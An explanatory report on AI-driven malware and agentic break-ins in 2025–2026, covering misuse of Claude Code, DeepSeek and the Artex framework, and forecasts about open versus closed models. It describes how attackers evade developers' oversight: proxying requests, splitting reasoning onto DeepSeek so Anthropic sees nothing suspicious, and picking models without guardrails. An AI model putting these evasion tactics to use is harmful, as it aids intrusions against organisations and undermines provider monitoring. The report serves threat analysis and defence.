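Recorded Future, a threat intelligence company, agrees with Trend Micro that AI malware is less advanced than its publicity suggests. Its paper *AI Malware* ranks cases from level 1 (experiments) to level 5 (campaigns that AI runs without human oversight). It puts MalTerminal, PROMPTFLUX and PromptLock at level 1, and LameHug and QUIETVAULT at level 3, where attackers make a model part of the attack itself. Among cases up to November 2025, the company found one disputed example at level 4 and none at level 5. It also found no confirmed malware that brought its own model to victims' computers.

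The two companies differ more in their forecasts. Recorded Future expects attackers to let models coordinate more of an attack, and it doesn't argue that revoked keys will hold them back. Ciancaglini and Sancho were considering the narrower technique of generating code while malware runs, so both forecasts could be right.

Counts of malware samples also suggest that the technique is uncommon, though they have large gaps. Unit 42's *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026) reported that only 12 of 405 AI-linked samples had appeared on customers' computers running its parent company's security software. Seven of the 12 were versions of FunkSec, ransomware that a model had probably helped to write, and Unit 42 doesn't describe any of the 12 as calling a model while running. But the data from those computers ended in June 2025, before CERT-UA reported LameHug, so it can't show how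 common such malware was in 2026.

Arctic Wolf Labs, the research arm of another security company, examined 22,331 files collected between February 2025 and February 2026 that its searches had linked to AI. About 8% (roughly 1,800) contained code for calling a model at runtime, and about 7% contained an API key. Much of this use was basic, such as choosing names or writing messages, and some of it may achieve nothing. Securitricks' *Analyzing the Current State of AI Use in Malware* (2026), a summary of other Unit 42 research, describes a password-stealing program whose calls to GPT-3.5-Turbo didn't work.

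Arctic Wolf found stronger signs that criminals use an open-weight model to write malware. More than half of the samples in a group it reviewed by hand had file names beginning with "deepseek". Some files also contained citation marks typical of DeepSeek's web-search mode, which suggests that whoever wrote them used a hosted chatbot instead of running the model themselves. But Arctic Wolf searched specifically for traces of DeepSeek, so its results probably overstate DeepSeek's share compared with models that leave fewer traces.

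## Break-ins run by AI agents, and what defenders expect next

An AI agent can carry out much of a break-in itself, running commands and using the results to choose what to try next. In the cases that made this public in 2025, the attackers used a closed model. During 2026, investigators increasingly found attackers using DeepSeek, whose weights are open.

### The Claude campaigns of 2025

In August 2025, Anthropic reported that a cybercriminal had used Claude Code, its programming agent, to extort organisations in several countries. Claude Code can run commands as well as write them, and the criminal used it to scout targets, collect passwords and get into networks. Anthropic said the attacks may have affected at least 17 organisations in a single month, including government bodies, healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions.

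Three months later, Anthropic disclosed an espionage campaign by a group it linked to the Chinese state. MSSP Alert's *Google*, a trade article on threats expected in 2026, reports that the group used Claude to try to break into about 30 companies around the world and succeeded in a few cases. AI agents did 80 to 90% of the work. People made four to six decisions in each attempt, which would come to roughly 120 to 180 across all 30 companies.

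Both campaigns were disclosed by Anthropic, which sees only the abuse of its own models. The lack of comparable reported DeepSeek cases in 2025 is therefore poor evidence that there were none.

### Criminals in early 2026

Criminals continued to use hosted models in early 2026. CJ Moses, Amazon's chief information security officer, described a Russian-speaking criminal who used several commercial AI services to compromise more than 600 FortiGate firewalls in over 55 countries. Moses took the case as a sign that such services let even unsophisticated attackers work at scale. Here too, "commercial" could refer to open or closed models, since a company can sell access to an open-weight model.

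Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest March-April 2026* (2026) describes several criminal operations that relied on Claude Code for weeks at a time. Check Point presented these operations as the next step after experimental state-sponsored attacks, although Anthropic had reported the extortion campaign before the espionage.

In May, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported a criminal group's zero-day exploit that Google believed AI had helped develop. A zero-day exploit uses a vulnerability before the software's maker has a fix for it, so developing one is harder than writing scripts. But signs that AI wrote a program are rarely enough to identify the model, let alone who hosted it.

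### Attackers turn to DeepSeek

A report that an attacker used Claude Code doesn't always mean they used Claude. Claude Code is a program on the user's computer that sends requests to a model and carries out the commands the model returns. Anthropic built it for Claude, but users can connect it to other companies' models.

The security company Deepwatch described a suspected Chinese state campaign in which DeepSeek-V4-Pro did the reasoning and Claude Code executed the commands. The attackers used the combination to write exploits, scout targets and set up servers, and they sought credentials for cloud systems and workplace messaging. If all the reasoning went to DeepSeek, Anthropic may not have received any requests that looked suspicious.

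In July 2026, Unit 42 published a case involving one person with no reported state backing. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI to Orchestrate Vulnerability Exploits* describes a Chinese-speaking operator who attacked internet-facing systems in Asia. The operator connected DeepSeek to Hermes Agent, an open-source agent framework, and sent it instructions over Telegram. Andy Piazza of Unit 42 said AI had let the operator "dramatically increase the speed and scale" of the attacks.

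That increase seems to have come mainly from the search for victims. OODA Loop's *Chinese-Speaking Threat Actor Harnesses AI Models for Autonomous Cyberattacks* reports that DeepSeek found targets and their vulnerabilities on its own, but that the confirmed damage came from manual exploitation.

The operator also used Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Unit 42 found that the operator sent requests from these two American tools through an outside proxy service to make them harder to trace, but connected to DeepSeek and Qwen directly through their developers' services. The operator may have expected less scrutiny from Chinese companies. The operator chose an open-weight model but gave up the privacy of self-hosting it.

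### Artex

Much of the evidence that attackers have moved to open-weight models comes from Artex. The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026), an alert issued on 13 November, describes how an operator states a goal in ordinary language and Artex's agents turn it into commands and run them, with little further human input. Some intrusions went from initial targeting to privileged access (administrator-like control) in under three hours. The FBI calls the agents "super intelligence" agents, but it uses the term to mean AI, not models that are smarter than people.

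Artex accepts closed models, including Claude and GPT. The FBI describes the alternatives (DeepSeek, GLM, Grok and Kimi) as "open-source or Chinese-origin models". Grok fits that description poorly, because its developer, xAI, is American and CrowdStrike classes it as a commercially hosted model.

Both criminals and state-backed groups use the framework. *Agentic Attacks in the Wild* (McCarthy and Ramati, 2026), a report for the security company Wiz, warns against treating Artex attacks as one campaign, because many unrelated operators are behind them. The victims include banks, governments, hospitals, manufacturers, and energy and telecommunications companies.

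The FBI's main criminal example is a series of attacks on South Korean financial institutions, in which the attacker stole personal information about roughly 67,000 people. CrowdStrike's *Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance* (2026) links the thefts to infrastructure the company had identified. AsiaOne's *CrowdStrike says China-based suspect used AI tools in South Korean bank hacks* (2026) reports that the suspect used Artex and Claude Code.

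Other coverage suggests a wider mix of models. The Korea Times' *Chinese-speaking hacker possibly linked to AI-driven attacks on S. Korean banks* (2026) is tagged with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, GLM-5.3 and Grok 4.6, so one criminal may have used both open-weight and closed models. *Chinese Hacker Deployed AI in Campaign Against South Korean Banks* (Coker, 2026) names Claude, while AsiaOne names Claude Code. That difference matters after the Deepwatch case, because only Coker's wording implies that a Claude model took part.

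Greig reported that Microsoft attributed an attack on ConnectWise, which makes IT management software, to Chinese state-backed users of Artex. Copies of the FBI's alert differ on what happened to ConnectWise's customers. The original wording was that the attack "enabled access to" more than 2,250 downstream tenants, meaning customers' separate accounts. The corrected wording, in JC Post's *FBI warning* (2026), is that it "resulted in attempted sign-ins" to them. The figure therefore counts the accounts the attackers tried to enter, and they could have entered far fewer.

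CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) describes another China-linked group, Vapor Panda, which used Artex with DeepSeek and a second commercial model. The group targeted more than 200 organisations, according to Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says China-Linked Group Used ARTEX AI Agents and DeepSeek* (2026). It carried out extensive intrusions at the foreign ministries of two Latin American countries and compromised an interior ministry in the Middle East. CrowdStrike recovered transcripts of the agents' work from a control server that the attackers had left exposed at times, and these transcripts are strong evidence of how the attackers used the models. Only CrowdStrike has attributed the campaign to Vapor Panda.

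### Why DeepSeek dominates on attackers' copies

The FBI cites two publications for its finding that DeepSeek's Flash models dominate on attacker-controlled copies of Artex, and one of the two for its account of the South Korean attacks. The FBI was therefore probably passing on other investigators' analysis, some of which may concern a single criminal's choice of models. The FBI does not say in the alert how many copies were examined.

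The copies of Artex that investigators can examine may also be unrepresentative. Artex originally exposed its control panel to the internet by default, often with a standard password, and McCarthy and Ramati found that many operators never secured it. These operators are the easiest to study because internet scans can find their panels. Operators careful enough to hide the panel might also be more likely to run a model privately.

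The FBI's three reasons for DeepSeek's lead (capability, low cost and a lack of visible guardrails) all make sense for an AI agent. An agent may send a model hundreds of requests during one intrusion, so the price of each request matters, and a single refusal can interrupt the intrusion.

Familiarity could be a fourth reason. In a count of exposed Artex control panels, 80% of the readable titles were in Chinese and 19% in English, according to The Hacker News' *ARTEX Was Taken Down But 7,596 New Consoles Showed Up Anyway* (2026). The title's language depends on the version installed and may not match the operator's own. But if most operators speak Chinese, many may use DeepSeek because they already know it, just as ChatGPT's general popularity explains much of its lead on criminal forums. American developers also restrict access from China, which makes Claude and GPT less convenient there.

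The mix of models could change as Artex spreads. Its developer removed the code from GitHub on 8 October 2026, but an English translation appeared the same day. Researchers counted 8,427 exposed panels between June and 24 November, and 7,596 of them first appeared after the removal. The number of new panels rose from fewer than ten a week in August to between 900 and 1,300 a week. The Hacker News notes that researchers and authorised testers ran many of the panels, and that a panel that moved to a new address was counted twice.

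### Who was running DeepSeek?

The available clues suggest attackers mostly used DeepSeek as a hosted service. The FBI doesn't specify where the models ran, but its alert describes Artex as connecting to "external LLM providers". The operator Unit 42 described used DeepSeek's own service. CrowdStrike describes Vapor Panda's models as "DeepSeek and another commercial LLM", which also suggests hosted use, though the phrase comes only from a summary.

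The hardware required is another reason to doubt that many attackers ran the model themselves. The smaller DeepSeek-V4 has 284 billion parameters, which would take up about 142 gigabytes if stored at four bits each, nearly nine times the memory that OpenAI's smaller gpt-oss model needs. A well-funded state group could buy or rent machines with that much memory, but a criminal who wants to attack hundreds of organisations cheaply has little reason to when a hosted service charges by use.

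Amazon found more direct evidence that some Artex users depended on other people's servers. From 3 October to 5 November 2026, its decoy systems received requests from Artex agents that contained the agents' operating memory from real campaigns, according to Moses. An agent normally sends its memory to the model that decides its next step, so the attackers probably mistook the decoys for AI services and used them without checking. Artex users with links to China had also stolen credentials to pay for their models, which they would not have needed to do if they had hosted everything themselves.

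A host can cut off an attacker who uses DeepSeek, but because the model's weights are open, the attacker can switch to another company that offers it or, with enough hardware, download and run it. Anthropic decides which companies may host Claude, so it can press all of them to stop the same abuse.

### What defenders expect next

Apparently no one has published a survey on whether security practitioners expect serious attacks to come from open or closed models. The available forecasts come from individual agencies and companies, most of which are more confident that automated attacks will increase than about which models attackers will use.

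The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), a notice dated 5 December, describes Artex as an example of a broader shift towards largely automated attacks. Moses and his colleagues at Amazon similarly concluded that such frameworks had "progressed from experimental use to sustained, multi-objective offensive operations", as quoted by Greig. McCarthy and Ramati had linked nine incidents to the trend by the end of October. Over the next three weeks, companies disclosed 20 more, and Wiz's incident responders received three times as many requests for help as before.

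In a November 2026 statement, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) described attackers combining automated tools with cheap open models or access from illegal resellers. The use of resellers fits Trend Micro's forecast that criminals would keep exploiting commercial models, but the use of open models suggests the forecast was too narrow for break-ins. The NCSC didn't estimate how much attackers rely on each.

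The most capable attacks will probably come from closed models first. In a British test in December 2026, two OpenAI models broke into a network whose defenders had strengthened its security. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026) that open-weight models trail closed ones by six to seven months in cyber security. If that gap holds, open-weight models could match the test result by June or July 2027. Until then, an attacker who needs that level of skill has to get past a closed model's guardrails and risk its developer noticing.

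Once an open-weight model matches a closed one, its developers can no longer withdraw it. Defenders can treat a closed model's results as a warning of what attackers may soon be able to run privately. But Kimi's uneven results suggest that the delay for a particular skill could be shorter or longer than six to seven months.

Closed models' lead matters less if attackers don't need the best model. The NCSC described the attacks it saw in autumn 2026 as faster, cheaper and more persistent but not novel, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (November 2026). They exploited known weaknesses, and good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them. The FBI likewise found that Artex is good at locating systems, such as supplier portals and old services, that get less attention than an organisation's main applications.

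For attacks of this kind, a cheaper model can be the better choice even if it fails more often. Suppose a closed model breaks into 4% of the organisations it attacks, at $10 per attempt, and an open-weight model breaks into 2%, at $1 per attempt. With $1,000, a criminal could attack 100 organisations with the closed model and breach 4, or attack 1,000 with the open one and breach 20. A criminal with stolen API keys could use the closed model without paying, which would change this calculation.

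Vapor Panda used DeepSeek in a campaign that breached several ministries, which suggests that an open-weight model can be useful against important targets when their defences have ordinary flaws. The group also used a second model, which may have done some of the harder work. Espionage groups still seem to have more reason to seek out the best closed model, because a spy who wants to enter one particular ministry can't make up for a weaker model by attacking many others.
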